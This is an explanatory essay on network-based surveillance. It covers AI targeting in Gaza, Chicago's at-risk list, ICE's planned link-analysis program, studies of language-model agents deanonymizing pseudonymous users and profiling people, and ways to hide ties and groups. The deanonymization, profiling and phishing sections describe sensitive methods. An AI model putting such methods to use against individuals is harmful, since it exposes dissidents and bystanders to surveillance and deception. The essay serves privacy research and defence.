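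*Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) describes a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war at which the chief of staff said that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and the chief of staff answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November 2023, the army said it had attacked 15,000, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. Ben Daniel argues that AI made this increase possible by producing targets quickly and making mass bombing look like thousands of separate, legally defensible decisions. He thinks a human signature on each strike reveals very little about who is being killed or on what scale.

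The target counts fit this argument but do not prove it. They include buildings, which another system, the Gospel, suggested. They also do not separate the effect of AI from the effect of a decision to bomb far more freely. In the same account, Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and told the army to bring down buildings, which suggests that the government might have bombed on a large scale without a list. There is better evidence that the systems made such a campaign easier to approve, because six officers described how little work each approval took.

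### Chicago's list of people at risk

Police in Chicago used a list that depended much more directly on ties. There was good reason to think this might work. In *Network Exposure and Homicide Victimization in an African American Community*, sociologists Papachristos and Wildeman (2014) linked people in a Chicago neighbourhood whom the police had arrested together. One connected group held less than 4% of the neighbourhood's population but accounted for 41% of its gun homicides. A person's odds of being killed were 57% lower with each additional step away from a homicide victim.

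In 2013 the police started a pilot of the Strategic Subject List, which named the 426 people a model rated as most at risk of involvement in gun violence. The model relied on co-arrest ties to people who had been murdered. The list was meant for prevention, and local commanders were expected to arrange some kind of intervention for the people on it.

Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, evaluated the pilot and found that only three of the 405 people killed over about the next year were on the list (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, *Predictions Put into Practice*, 2016). In a city of 2.7 million, that means people on the list were about 47 times as likely to be killed as the average resident, although three deaths are too few for a precise estimate. Even so, more than 99% of the people on the list were not killed.

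People on the list were also no less likely than similar people not on it to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers may have used the list, which was intended to prevent violence, as a source of leads for solving shootings. The extra arrests would make the model look more accurate, since it had predicted that the people listed would be involved in shootings.

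The police department replied that RAND had tested an early version. Later versions scored almost 400,000 people, mainly on their own records of arrests and of being shot, and relied much less on who had been arrested with whom. The department stopped using the scores in 2019. In 2020 the city's inspector general said they were unreliable and could penalise people for arrests that had not led to a conviction.

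### Link charts for immigration enforcement

In September 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) published plans for analysts to map the connections of people who interest its deportation branch. The program, ERO ONE (Enforcement and Removal Operations Overwatch and National Security Enforcement), does not exist yet. Smith (2026), in *ICE Forecasts $100M Intelligence Analyst Support Requirement*, reports that the contract would cost more than $100 million and run until February 2032. ICE expected to invite bids around 10 December 2026 and choose a contractor in early 2027.

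The most detailed document is a draft statement of work that includes "network, link, and relationship analysis". Wriston and Chapin (2026) report in *ICE plans intel units in every field office to research immigrants* that it would put 142 contract analysts in 24 field offices and several national centres. The analysts would need top-secret clearances, use classified and unclassified information, and draw diagrams connecting people, organisations, places and events. ICE would use this work when planning operations.

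Analysts would look for "known, reported, or potential relationships", according to the draft quoted in *ICE Is Building a Spy Shop. Here's the Blueprint* (Manríquez, 2026). Link prediction tries to find potential relationships, but the draft does not require analysts to use a model. They could infer a relationship from a shared address or from two people being in the same place. They would also have to judge how significant and reliable each relationship was, which is a sensible safeguard if they do it well.

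The draft also leaves some decisions to government staff. Contractors may not choose whom ICE targets, decide whether it acts or make final judgements about threats. This is a real check, but its value depends on how closely officials examine the contractors' analysis. In Gaza, officers also formally approved each target, but by their own account they sometimes took only 20 seconds. ICE has more time than an army choosing air strikes, so its officials would not necessarily be as careless.

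Manríquez points out that the draft sets no limit on how many steps analysts may go from the person they are investigating, or on when they may add a US citizen to a chart. If everyone has 50 contacts, one person's chart would have 50 people at the first step and up to 2,450 more at the second. A relative who signed a lease or a colleague who offered lifts to work could appear on the chart without having done anything wrong.

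ICE says that removing people who have broken US law is a national public-safety priority. Its *Performance Work Statement* (2025), a draft for a separate contract to search public sources and social media, says the agency has a continuing need for analysts to help identify and locate people who threaten public safety or national security. ICE also describes officers at a Texas intelligence centre using shared databases to find people with criminal records and investigate gang affiliations. Mapping ties is a reasonable way to look for someone who has moved in with relatives, or to investigate a gang whose members work together, but it provides much weaker evidence that an associate is dangerous.

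Martha Duncan, a retired Defense Department intelligence official, accepts much of this case. In *Who Watches the Watchers?* (Duncan, 2026), she argues that relationship analysis can reveal connections relevant to a specific threat but can also sweep in relatives, friends and neighbours who have done nothing wrong. She wants rules on which sources analysts may use, who checks them, how people can get mistakes corrected and when ICE deletes records.

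Stanley (2026), in *$100 Million ICE “Intelligence” Program is a Domestic Secret Police Agency*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, argues that network analysis implies mass surveillance and guilt by association. He also expects the analysts to use AI to sift through data on large numbers of Americans. The draft describes a team of human analysts, so the AI is his prediction, though a plausible one given how other agencies use similar data. Wimbish (2026), in *ICE Planning $100 Million ‘Nightmare’ Domestic Spy Program*, reports that intelligence experts expect the government to use the program against political opponents as well as immigrants. The draft does not mention political opponents, but it is too vague about whom the analysts would investigate to rule this out.

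ICE already has some tools for mapping people's connections. The *Statement of Work* (2023) from its investigations branch describes SocialNet, a commercial tool that collects online data and "renders directed graphs for link analysis". A directed graph is a network whose ties have a direction, such as one account following another. Wriston and Chapin add that ICE buys facial recognition and web-scraping tools and has asked companies for phone location data. ICE has published no figures on how often the relationships on its charts are wrong or how often the charts lead to arrests.

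### Watching activists

The evidence that US agencies pick out activists by their connections is weaker than the evidence that they watch what activists say. *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (Sledge and Biddle, 2026) describes a bulletin that an intelligence-sharing centre inside the Philadelphia police department wrote about threats to AI data centres. The centre had found posts by critics of AI, including one by someone who wanted to "burn down" data centres and others that referred to an anti-robot movement in the novel *Dune*. It treated "disruptive First Amendment activity", which covers some protest, as a sign of risk from violent extremists.

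The centre based the bulletin on posts and news reports, not on a network of who knew whom. It also acknowledged that it had no specific information about plans to attack data centres in the area. It argues that police should prepare for attacks before anyone announces a plan, and a threat to burn down a building deserves some attention. But many people criticise data centres and very few attack them, so picking people out by their criticism, like picking them out by courier-like travel patterns, would mostly identify people who pose no threat.

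A list of activists would become more intrusive if agencies added the activists' connections. Stanley says that NSPM-7, a presidential directive from September 2025, tells agencies to investigate nonprofits, activists and donors. The administration presents it as a measure against organised political violence. Funding and membership records can help investigators trace who paid for a violent act, but they also identify everyone who gave money to a lawful organisation.

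It is not clear whether the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, already keeps such a list. In February 2026 the watchdog Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW, 2026) asked the department for records about an alleged database of protesters, including any privacy assessments and legal advice. The request indicates that CREW suspected a database existed, but it is not evidence that one does.

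The department also has an ordinary reason to monitor some hostile posts. ICE's *Statement of Objectives* asks a contractor to check electronic information about the agency's senior leaders for threats against them. This is a much narrower task than looking for threatening people among everyone who opposes deportations, but it becomes broader if investigators also treat the friends and followers of whoever posted a threat as suspects.

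## What does more capable AI change?

Using a network to expose someone takes several steps: collecting data, matching records that belong to the same person, extracting ties from text, inferring what is missing, and acting on the result. Language models have made the first three steps much cheaper and matching more accurate. There is much less evidence that they are better at inferring hidden ties from recorded ones.

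### Collecting data

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built a language-model agent that searches the web and chooses its own next steps. It starts with a person's name and main affiliation, writes search queries, discards results that look irrelevant and reads the rest. It adds, corrects or deletes facts in a profile, then decides what to search for next based on what is missing. The researchers tested it on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part, and checked the facts by hand.

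With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found about 96 facts per person for under $3, and about 89 of them (93%) were right. Human experts found about 15 facts in 18 minutes and made no mistakes. The software around the model mattered as much as the model, since the same model with only ordinary web search listed about 17 facts per person, of which 4% were right.

Chen and colleagues deliberately chose people with long public records, so their results offer little evidence about people who rarely appear online. Much of what an agent finds about a person may come from others, such as a university that announces its prize winners. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) reports that web-browsing models can retrieve and profile a social media user given only a username or profile link. Both studies profiled people one at a time. Agents could plausibly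 collect a whole community's ties in the same way, but neither study tested this.

### Matching records of one person

Matching two accounts to one person enlarges a network, even if nobody records a new tie. Suppose Nadia has 40 contacts on a professional site, under her real name, and 30 different contacts on a forum, under a pseudonym. An observer who treats the accounts as two people sees 1,215 pairs of people who share one of the accounts as a contact. Merging the accounts adds 1,200 pairs (40 × 30) made up of one contact from each site, and it attaches Nadia's name to the groups she joined on the forum. A wrong merge causes errors on the same scale, because it gives her a stranger's contacts and memberships.

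Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how well language models can find the person behind a pseudonymous account. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarised each user's posts and removed names, usernames and links. An agent then searched the web for the person. It correctly identified 226 of the 338 (67%), named the wrong person for 25, and gave no name for about a quarter, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

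In a separate test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. A language model wrote a short biography from each account's posts, and an embedding model turned each biography into a list of numbers. For each LinkedIn profile, a second language model chose one of the 100 accounts with the most similar lists, or none. A stronger model then checked the choice and gave it a confidence score, so the researchers could set how confident a match had to be to count.

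| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Matching on attributes such as employer and city | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity of biographies | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Similarity, then a choice and check by language models | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The first row adapts an older attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. At 99% precision, the last method found about 445 of the 987 people and made four or five mistakes.

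These people were easier targets than usual. Someone who links to their LinkedIn profile is not trying to hide, so may mention their job and city more freely. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that this probably inflates recall. When they matched Reddit users across film communities using only opinions about films, recall at 99% precision was 2.8%. At 90% precision, it was 3.1% for users who had discussed one film in both places and 48.1% for those who had discussed at least ten.

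Every LinkedIn profile in the main matching test also had a true match among the candidates. A real search would include many people with no account on the site. Lermen and colleagues give the precision as:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Here π is the share of people who have a match, and TPR is the recall. FMR is the chance of choosing a wrong account for someone who has a match, and FPIR is the chance of choosing any account for someone who has none. If recall is 45% and both error rates are 0.45%, precision is 99% when everyone has a match, 91% when one person in 10 does, 50% when one in 100 does, and 9% when one in 1,000 does.

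An attacker can compensate by accepting only matches with higher confidence. In a further test on Reddit accounts, the researchers estimated that an attack could keep 90% precision and about 9% recall even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is fragile because the test included only about 5,000 people without an account. At that rarity, 90% precision allows about one false match per million such people, so none of those tested can have produced a false match at the strictest threshold. If the false-match rate were actually one in 5,000, the test would still find none more than a third of the time, and the precision would be about 4%.

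In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested newer models on 822 invented interviews, each using public facts about a real person who had identified themselves on Reddit, with the name left out. The five best set-ups identified 47–48% of the people. The main difficulty was finding the person, because the right name appeared in the search results for at most 53% of the interviews. When it did appear, the models chose it 91% of the time. Three models that anyone can download identified 15–28% of the people without searching, from what they had learned in training. Automatically masking names and places gave little protection, since at least one model could still identify 85% of a sample of the interviews that had been identifiable before masking.

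Mistakes can also expose strangers. When the right person was in the results but a model did not choose them, it named a specific wrong person 82% of the time. For the six strongest set-ups, keeping only the names marked as high-confidence raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%.

Success on real data varies widely with what people have written. Wen and Li searched for the people behind 1,250 interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published without names, and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. Lermen and colleagues focused on 33 scientists in the same collection who had described their past research, and believed they had identified nine. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) matched anonymous chatbot conversations to users' earlier ones. They linked at least one conversation for 50–75% of people in a collection of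 coding chats, but for at most about 10% in a collection of general chats. At these success rates, they also accepted a false match for 10% of the users who had no earlier conversations on file.

### Turning text into ties

Older network studies mostly needed data that already listed ties, such as friend lists or phone logs. Language models can extract ties from ordinary prose, so interviews, court files and messages can also serve as sources.

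*Extracting Social Connections from Finnish Karelian Refugee Interviews Using LLMs* (Laato, Kanerva and colleagues, 2025) draws on 89,339 short interviews with families whom Finland resettled after the Second World War. The researchers asked models to list each spouse's hobbies and organisations, such as a hunting club or a trade union. These lists connect people who belonged to the same club, even if neither mentioned the other. On a hand-checked sample, GPT-4 had an F-score, which combines precision and recall, of 88.8%, while two human readers scored 96.9% and 85.6%. The model needed instructions but no training examples, which is the main way it saves work over earlier methods.

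The task was fairly easy because the interviews named the organisations outright. Court documents are harder. *FineREX* (Feldman, Meher and Domeniconi, 2026) used 512 short passages from American human-smuggling cases, in which two students had labelled the relationships between people and the relationships linking people to places, vehicles and organisations. Llama 3.3 70B, a large general model, found only 15% of the labelled relationships, and 53% of those it reported were correct. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on the labelled passages found 57%, with the same share correct.

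Errors at this rate compound when someone uses the extracted network for link prediction, because two people appear to share a contact only if the model extracts both ties. If errors are independent, about 28% of the apparent shared contacts would be real (0.53²), and about two thirds of the real ones would be missing (1 − 0.57²). Newer models would probably do better, since both models here date from 2024, but investigators would still need hand-labelled passages to check.

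A document may also call one person "Sai Deshpande", "Mr. Deshpande" and "the driver". A program that treats these as three people splits that person's ties among them. *LINK-KG* (Meher, Domeniconi and Correa-Cabrera, 2025) used language models to merge such references in smuggling cases, which left 45% fewer duplicate nodes than earlier methods.

The volume of text is no longer much of an obstacle. *A City of Millions* (2025) describes extracting characters and their relationships from about 70,000 books with one of Google's cheaper models. Private messages leave out much that a novelist would explain, and nobody has shown that a government or company can turn a comparable volume of them into an accurate network of real people.

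### Inferring ties and traits

The most direct test on a network is the co-authorship study *Can LLMs Predict Academic Collaboration?*, in which Adamic-Adar generally beat a language model when true ties were rare. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-72B two scientists' profiles, including their institutions and research topics, and asked whether the pair would write a paper together. In the earliest period, 47 of the 5,000 pairs did. The model found 43 of them, but it also wrongly flagged at least 60% of the other pairs, or about 3,000. Its precision was therefore at most 1.4%, compared with 0.9% for random guessing.

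The profiles could in principle help most where the ties provide no information. About four fifths of new collaborations were between scientists with no common co-author. The model's AUC for such pairs was 0.65 in one period and 0.87 in another, but each test had only one true collaboration among 500 pairs, so the AUC shows only how high that pair ranked. Multiplying the two scientists' citation counts did better in both periods. The profiles also included research topics from papers written after the period the model had to predict, which may have inflated its results.

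Giving Qwen2.5 the network scores as well made its predictions worse, because it relied too heavily on them. Separate models for text and ties may therefore work better than one model that reads everything, though Qwen2.5 is now old and a stronger model might combine the two better.

Language models have made more progress in inferring traits. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, GPT-4o inferred whether Reddit users were Republicans or Democrats from posts in communities that were not about politics. Using all of a user's posts in one such community, it had an F-score of 0.61, where guessing would give 0.50. Taking the majority among its most confident guesses for each user raised the score to 0.80. On a debating site, the same method reached 0.69. Unlike the older classifiers, the method needed no training on users whose politics were known.

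The Reddit sample was half Republican and half Democrat, and everyone in it had posted popular comments in a partisan community. It therefore has the same weakness as the older Twitter studies, which worked best on people with obvious politics. The result does not show how well GPT-4o would do on people with weak or mixed views.

Because models write fluently, a reader may also find an unsupported inference as convincing as a correct one. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), a study of young people's private messages, separates correct inferences about things someone did not want to reveal from plausible judgements about their state of mind that the messages do not support. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Peddinti and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 240 Americans, found that participants were only slightly better than chance at guessing which traits a model could infer from a short text. When they tried to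 rewrite the text to prevent the inference, they succeeded 28% of the time.

### Acting on the result

There is good evidence that models can use a profile to deceive the person it describes. Lermen and colleagues cite an experiment by Heiding and colleagues in which agents collected public information about people and sent them personalised phishing emails. People clicked the links about as often as those in emails written by human experts. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Data Privacy* that models let attackers run such campaigns on a larger scale and with less skill.

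These studies describe the use of these methods against dissidents as a risk but do not document it. Lermen and colleagues, for example, say that governments could link pseudonymous accounts to journalists and activists. Developers' rules on surveillance may restrict some uses of their models, but they offer less protection when anyone can download a capable model. Two of the five best set-ups in AgentDoxx used downloadable models.

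As identification gets cheaper, careful checking also becomes more expensive by comparison. If an agency ran 100,000 accounts through an agent at the rates in the first Hacker News test, it would pay between $100,000 and $400,000 and receive about 67,000 correct names and 7,400 wrong ones. An investigator who spent an hour checking each name would need about 37 working years. The agency would be tempted to act on the names unchecked, or after a check as brief as the 20 seconds one Israeli officer described.

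### What better models cannot overcome

No model can recover information that is absent from its data. If two pairs of people have identical records and only one pair has a tie, every model must give both pairs the same score. A more capable model still cannot find a smuggler in phone records if the smuggler never uses a phone.

Bagrow and colleagues tried to measure such a limit for Twitter posts. They estimated the entropy of each user's writing, which is the average uncertainty about the next word. It was typically about 6.6 bits, equivalent to a fair choice among 97 words (2^6.6). They converted this into Π, the highest possible chance of guessing the next word, using a result called Fano's inequality. With a vocabulary of N words and an entropy of h bits, the limit satisfies:

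h = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

For 6.6 bits and 5,000 words, Π is about 54%, close to the 53% average they found. It can be this high because context makes many words almost certain, while a few could be nearly anything.

Adding the posts of a user's closest contact raised the limit by 1.9 percentage points, and adding those of 15 contacts raised it by 6.9. Extrapolating to many contacts gave the limits of 61% without the user's own posts and 64% with them. Contacts with many ties revealed less than those with few, as in link prediction.

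These limits apply to any method that uses only those posts. A language model could in principle exceed them because it also has knowledge from its training data. The limits also concern words, not ties or traits. Still, the study shows that gains shrink as an observer adds more data of the same kind. Matching accounts and extracting ties from text matter because they add data of a different kind.

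The data available to a model can limit how well it identifies an author. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) asked a GPT-4.1 agent to list 20 possible authors of an unsigned news article. The model included the true author 1.2% of the time when it used web search and its own knowledge, and 78.1% of the time when it used a prepared database of journalists and their articles.

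Better models also do not fix the shortage of verified labels. Without labels, an agency may not know how often even an excellent model is wrong. The analysts behind SKYNET had seven known couriers, and researchers can study covert groups only after someone has exposed them. Du and colleagues point out that a good test of profiling would need many real people's activity alongside their true sensitive traits, and that collecting this data would raise serious ethical problems. Invented people are a safer substitute, but they may not behave like real ones.

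Better models can overcome a low base rate by reducing false alarms, but the false alarm rate must be very low. In the city of a million people with 50 members of a covert group, a model with 90% recall would need a false alarm rate of about one in 22,000, rather than the one in 100 assumed earlier, for half its flags to be right. To confirm such a low rate, an agency would need to test the model on far more than 22,000 known non-members.

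### Is the main change cost or accuracy?

Lermen and colleagues argue that AI mainly reduces the time and money needed to identify people. A skilled investigator would also recognise the clues their models used, but might need hours where the models need minutes. *Profiling for Pennies* partly supports this, since human experts made fewer mistakes than its agent, but the agent found far more for a few dollars. Pseudonyms have protected most people because nobody thought identifying them was worth several hours of work, so faster and cheaper identification could by itself expose many people.

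There is also good evidence that accuracy has improved, at least compared with older software. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), agents given the sparsest version of the Netflix matching problem identified 79.2% of the people, compared with 56.0% for a classical algorithm. In the paper's other tests, agents sometimes linked data to individuals without being asked to identify anyone. In the LinkedIn test, letting the checking model reason for longer raised recall at 99% precision from 36.0% to 45.1% on the same data.

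Wen and Li describe the progress from GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) to GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) as a "qualitative shift". On 143 interviews that at least one model could identify, the older model with web search named the right person 42% of the time and the newer one 95%. This comparison overstates a year's progress, because GPT-4.1 Mini was a small, cheap model even when it was new. Their five best set-ups scored within 1.3 points of one another, with a top score of 48%. A better model could still improve on that, because at least one model succeeded on 506 of the 822 interviews (62%).

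The two views are compatible because they compare models with different things. Models are much more accurate than older matching programs, but none of these studies gave skilled investigators the same accounts and plenty of time. Matching has clearly become both cheaper and more accurate. The evidence that models lower the cost of extracting ties from text is stronger than the evidence that they improve accuracy, which ranges from near-human on simple interviews to poor on court files. In the only direct test where true ties were realistically rare, a formula from 2003 predicted hidden ties from recorded ones better than a language model did.

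## How can people and platforms keep ties and groups hidden?

People can make a tie or a group harder to infer by changing some of their own connections, and platforms can help by showing less of the network. Researchers treat the first approach as a contest between a seeker and an evader. The seeker scores pairs of people and looks at the highest-ranked ones. The evader has a secret tie and can add or remove a few recorded ties to lower that pair's rank.

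Waniek and colleagues proved in 2018 that choosing the best changes to a network to hide ties is NP-complete for nine common scores, including common neighbours, Adamic-Adar and resource allocation, so no known method finds the best choice quickly for every network. The problem is hard because each new tie also changes the scores of other pairs, which affects the ranking.

Lowering just one pair's score by deleting ties is much easier. Zhou, Michalak and Vorobeychik (2019) explain in *Adversarial Robustness of Similarity-Based Link Prediction* that the best way is to cut one tie for each mutual friend. For most of the scores, it doesn't matter which of the two people cuts it, so two people with four mutual friends could each drop a different two.

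### Removing and adding ties

Waniek and colleagues proposed two rules that work well but are not optimal. The first is to drop ties to mutual friends, starting with whoever knows the most of the evader's secret contacts. The second is to add ties to people who do not know the secret contact but have many friends the evader does not know. The new ties raise the scores of other pairs, which may then exceed the secret pair's score.

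Suppose Ines and Jonas want to hide their relationship. Each has ten recorded friends, including three mutual friends who have 3, 10 and 100 ties. The table shows how Ines could change their score. Jaccard, another of the nine scores, divides the number of mutual friends by the total number of distinct friends Ines and Jonas have.

| What Ines does | Common neighbours | Adamic-Adar | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
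| Nothing | 3 | 1.56 | 0.18 |
| Drops the mutual friend with 3 ties | 2 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| Drops the mutual friend with 100 ties | 2 | 1.34 | 0.12 |
| Adds someone Jonas does not know | 3 | 1.56 | 0.17 |
| Drops someone Jonas does not know | 3 | 1.56 | 0.19 |
| Adds a friend of Jonas who has 10 ties | 4 | 2.00 | 0.24 |

The last two rows show how a careless change can make the tie easier to find. Waniek, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *How to Hide One's Relationships from Link Prediction Algorithms*, found that random changes often backfired.

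The 2018 paper tested the two rules on the phone records of 248,763 customers of a European operator, who had 829,725 ties. For each score, the researchers took the 1,000 highest-ranked ties and let one person in each tie make ten changes to hide it. Removing ties reduced both the AUC and the average precision of the seeker's ranking. Adding ties reduced average precision by less and did not reduce the AUC. Alternating between the two rules brought no extra benefit.

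Adding ties did so little because the network is so large. Customers had 6.7 contacts each on average, so a new tie gives about 13 other pairs a new mutual contact, out of about 31 billion pairs in the network. If 13 pairs move above a secret tie near the top of the ranking, average precision falls noticeably, but the AUC barely changes.

Removing ties can also do little to hide a relationship until the pair has no mutual contacts left. If every customer had seven contacts, at most 5.2 million pairs could share a contact, so a secret pair with even one mutual contact would be in the top 0.02% of the ranking. This is one likely reason hiding was harder in larger and sparser networks in the researchers' simulations.

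Ordinary people would have to give up many of their contacts to hide ties this way. In the 2019 version of the phone test, evaders with at least nine contacts hid three ties by making five changes. Removing contacts again worked far better than adding them, but someone with nine contacts would have to stop phoning more than half of them, and the average customer about three quarters.

The rules are simple, but people do not seem to find them by intuition. In *Human intuition as a defense against attribute inference*, Waniek, Suri and colleagues (2023) recruited 1,168 people online for several privacy tasks. In one, participants saw a small artificial network with a secret tie and chose three of eight possible changes, four of which helped a lot to hide the tie and four very little. They did about as well as random choice and much worse than an algorithm. They had no training and did not know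 the people in the network, so they might do better with their own friends. Still, someone who guesses could give up friends and gain little privacy.

### A seeker who expects evasion

Dropping a tie does not remove it from older copies of the network. A seeker who has kept an older copy can restore the missing ties, as Waniek and colleagues acknowledge, so the evader would have to avoid making the recorded contact in the first place. Unfriending someone may hide the tie from a stranger who scrapes the network next month, but not from a platform that keeps its history.

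A seeker can also check some ties by other means, such as interviewing several witnesses or monitoring communications. Zhou and colleagues tested this on artificial networks of 500 people in which the seeker wanted to know which of ten well-connected people had ties to each other. About 5,000 other pairs could affect the answer. When the researchers' method selected the pairs, reliable checks on 100 of them (2%) prevented almost 60% of the damage that evasion did to the common neighbours score, and 500 checks prevented around 80%. Checking random pairs had almost no effect.

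Evasion had increased the seeker's prediction error by only about 7% in this test. Because that error covers all 45 pairs among the ten people, the result shows that a few checks can keep predictions accurate overall, but not how often they would expose the particular tie someone wanted to hide.

### Hiding an important person

Some people care more about concealing their position in a network than any one tie. Investigators often use **centrality**, a measure of a person's importance in the network, to look for leaders. Degree centrality counts a person's ties, closeness centrality measures how few steps separate them from everyone else, and betweenness centrality measures how often they lie on the shortest paths between others.

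*Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* (Waniek, Michalak and colleagues, 2016) proposed a rule called ROAM (Remove One, Add Many). The leader drops their best-connected contact, then introduces that person to several of the leader's least-connected contacts. Suppose a leader has eight ties and a deputy has six. The leader makes four changes, dropping the deputy and introducing them to three others. The leader now has seven ties and the deputy has eight, so the deputy looks more important.

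Using this rule twice on a network of the 11 September attackers disguised the leading position of Mohamed Atta, one of the ringleaders. The leader loses a direct tie to a key contact but can still reach that person through others. In simulations of how influence spreads, a leader who made four changes at a time kept or increased their influence in four of six cases. The rule also makes the deputy more likely to attract attention.

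A person can also spread their contacts across several networks. Someone with 12 contacts could keep four on the phone, four on email and four on a messaging app. They would look unimportant in each network without losing any contacts, but a seeker who combines the three would still count 12. Waniek, Michalak and Rahwan (2019), in *Hiding in Multilayer Networks*, found that measures based on all the networks together were harder to evade than measures of each one separately. Using language models to match accounts across networks therefore directly threatens this strategy.

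Other versions of the contest give each side more options. In *Strategic Evasion of Centrality Measures*, Waniek, Woźnica and colleagues (2021) let the seeker choose a centrality measure, expecting the evader to try to mislead it. They also proved that the evader's problem is NP-complete even for degree centrality if the evader must rank below a set number of other people and can change only nearby ties. In *Hiding in Temporal Networks* (Waniek, Holme and Rahwan, 2021), the seeker also knows when each contact took place. Hiding turned out to be somewhat easier in this setting, because the evader can change when contacts happen as well as whether they happen.

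### Hiding a whole group

Community detection algorithms divide a network into groups with many ties inside them and few ties between them. A group can hide from these algorithms by following the 2016 paper's rule, DICE (Disconnect Internally, Connect Externally), in which members drop some ties to each other and add some to outsiders.

The researchers measured concealment as the average of two scores. The first is higher when the algorithm scatters the members across more groups, and the second is the share of outsiders who end up in a group with at least one member. Suppose a network of 12 people includes four members. If the algorithm puts those four together in a group with no one else, both scores are 0. If it finds three groups of four, and two of them contain two members each, the scores are 0.25 and 0.5, for an average of 0.375. If it finds four groups of three with one member in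 each, both scores are 1.

DICE worked to varying degrees against seven algorithms and was least effective against Infomap. Waniek and colleagues point out that members have to drop real ties, which existed for a reason, and add fake ones purely as camouflage. Adding ties also depends on outsiders accepting them, so a group that cannot find enough willing outsiders has to drop more ties between its own members.

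GNNs are harder to mislead because they also use people's features. Manatova, Moriano and Camp (2026), in *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks*, extended DICE to change features as well. Their method, FCom-DICE, replaces a member's features with another community's average when the member gains a tie to that community.

The researchers tested the method on artificial networks of 1,000 people. The improvement over DICE was largest where only 1% of each person's ties left their community. In some of these networks, the first concealment score was more than 20 times as high as with DICE, mainly because DICE had hidden almost nothing. Where ties and features already blurred the boundaries between communities, the gains were as low as 8% for the first score and 2% for the second. On a real network of 4,039 Facebook users, the gains were small when the researchers gave the users invented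 features, but the gain in the first score was considerably larger with their real ones.

To get close to its full effect, FCom-DICE needed a number of changes equal to 20–30% of the community's internal ties, but the network's overall pattern of ties reliably looked normal only up to 15%. A group of 20 people who all know each other has 190 ties, so 15% would mean dropping about 14 real ties and adding 14 false ones, and 30% would mean about 28 of each. A seeker with an older copy of the network could spot even the smaller number.

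FCom-DICE also assumes that its user knows the whole network and everyone's features. It therefore suits an operator, such as a platform or company, that wants to protect a group before sharing data, rather than the group's members.

Two factors explained most of the differences in how well communities could hide: the ratio of outside to inside ties, and the similarity of members' features to those of other communities. This creates a dilemma for a covert group, because keeping apart from everyone else leaves link prediction few shared contacts to use, but a tight group with few outside ties is also the easiest kind for community detection to find.

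### What platforms can do

Platforms can hide ties from outsiders without users having to remove friends. The most common control lets users hide their friend lists, but a tie disappears from view only if both people hide theirs. If 5% of users hide their lists and choose independently, only 0.25% of ties disappear. If half do, close to the share found in New York in 2011, only a quarter of ties disappear. Mutual friends can also remain visible to people who know both users.

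A platform can hide a tie on both people's lists by hiding everyone's list at once. After the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, Facebook temporarily stopped people from viewing or searching the friend lists of accounts in Afghanistan and gave users there a quick way to lock their profiles. LinkedIn also hid its Afghan users' connections. Such measures hide ties between users within the country, but an Afghan user can still appear on the friend list of a relative abroad. They also cannot remove copies that someone made earlier or protect a person whose phone is searched at a checkpoint.

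Facebook's response probably made some people harder to find, but there is no good public evidence of how many, because neither the company nor outside researchers could observe whom the Taliban would otherwise have identified through friend lists.

Limits on scraping mostly slow it down. The researchers who collected 90,269 New Orleans profiles in five days would have needed about 90 days with one account if Facebook had allowed each account 1,000 profiles a day, but with 18 accounts they would still have finished in about five. Such limits are therefore more useful against a curious individual than against an organisation that can create or buy accounts.

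Contact upload creates a different risk, because a platform that collects phone numbers can also let people use them to find profiles. In 2021 Facebook said that scrapers had used its contact importer before September 2019 to match phone numbers to profiles, and that it had since changed the feature. The change did not protect the more than 500 million people whose details were already circulating.

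Private contact discovery lets an app find which of a user's contacts have joined without giving the company the address book. Scrambling each phone number with a standard one-way function (a hash) is not enough, because there are only 10 billion possible ten-digit numbers and a computer that tests a billion a second could try them all in ten seconds. In 2017 the messaging app Signal announced a system that compares contacts inside a protected part of the server's processor, which Signal's own staff are not supposed to be able to read. This addresses the main source of shadow profiles, though users have to trust the processor's protection. It also does not stop someone from looking up numbers one by one, so the app needs to limit how many each account can check.

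Hiding a friend list conceals ties from strangers but not from the platform. Private contact discovery keeps a user's contacts hidden from the platform itself. Differential privacy limits what others can learn about a single tie from data or models the platform releases.

### Why one person's caution is not enough

Some people avoid social networks to protect their privacy, but Horvát and colleagues showed that a platform could still predict ties between two people who had never joined. Non-members cannot hide these ties by unfriending anyone, because the relevant records belong to other people.

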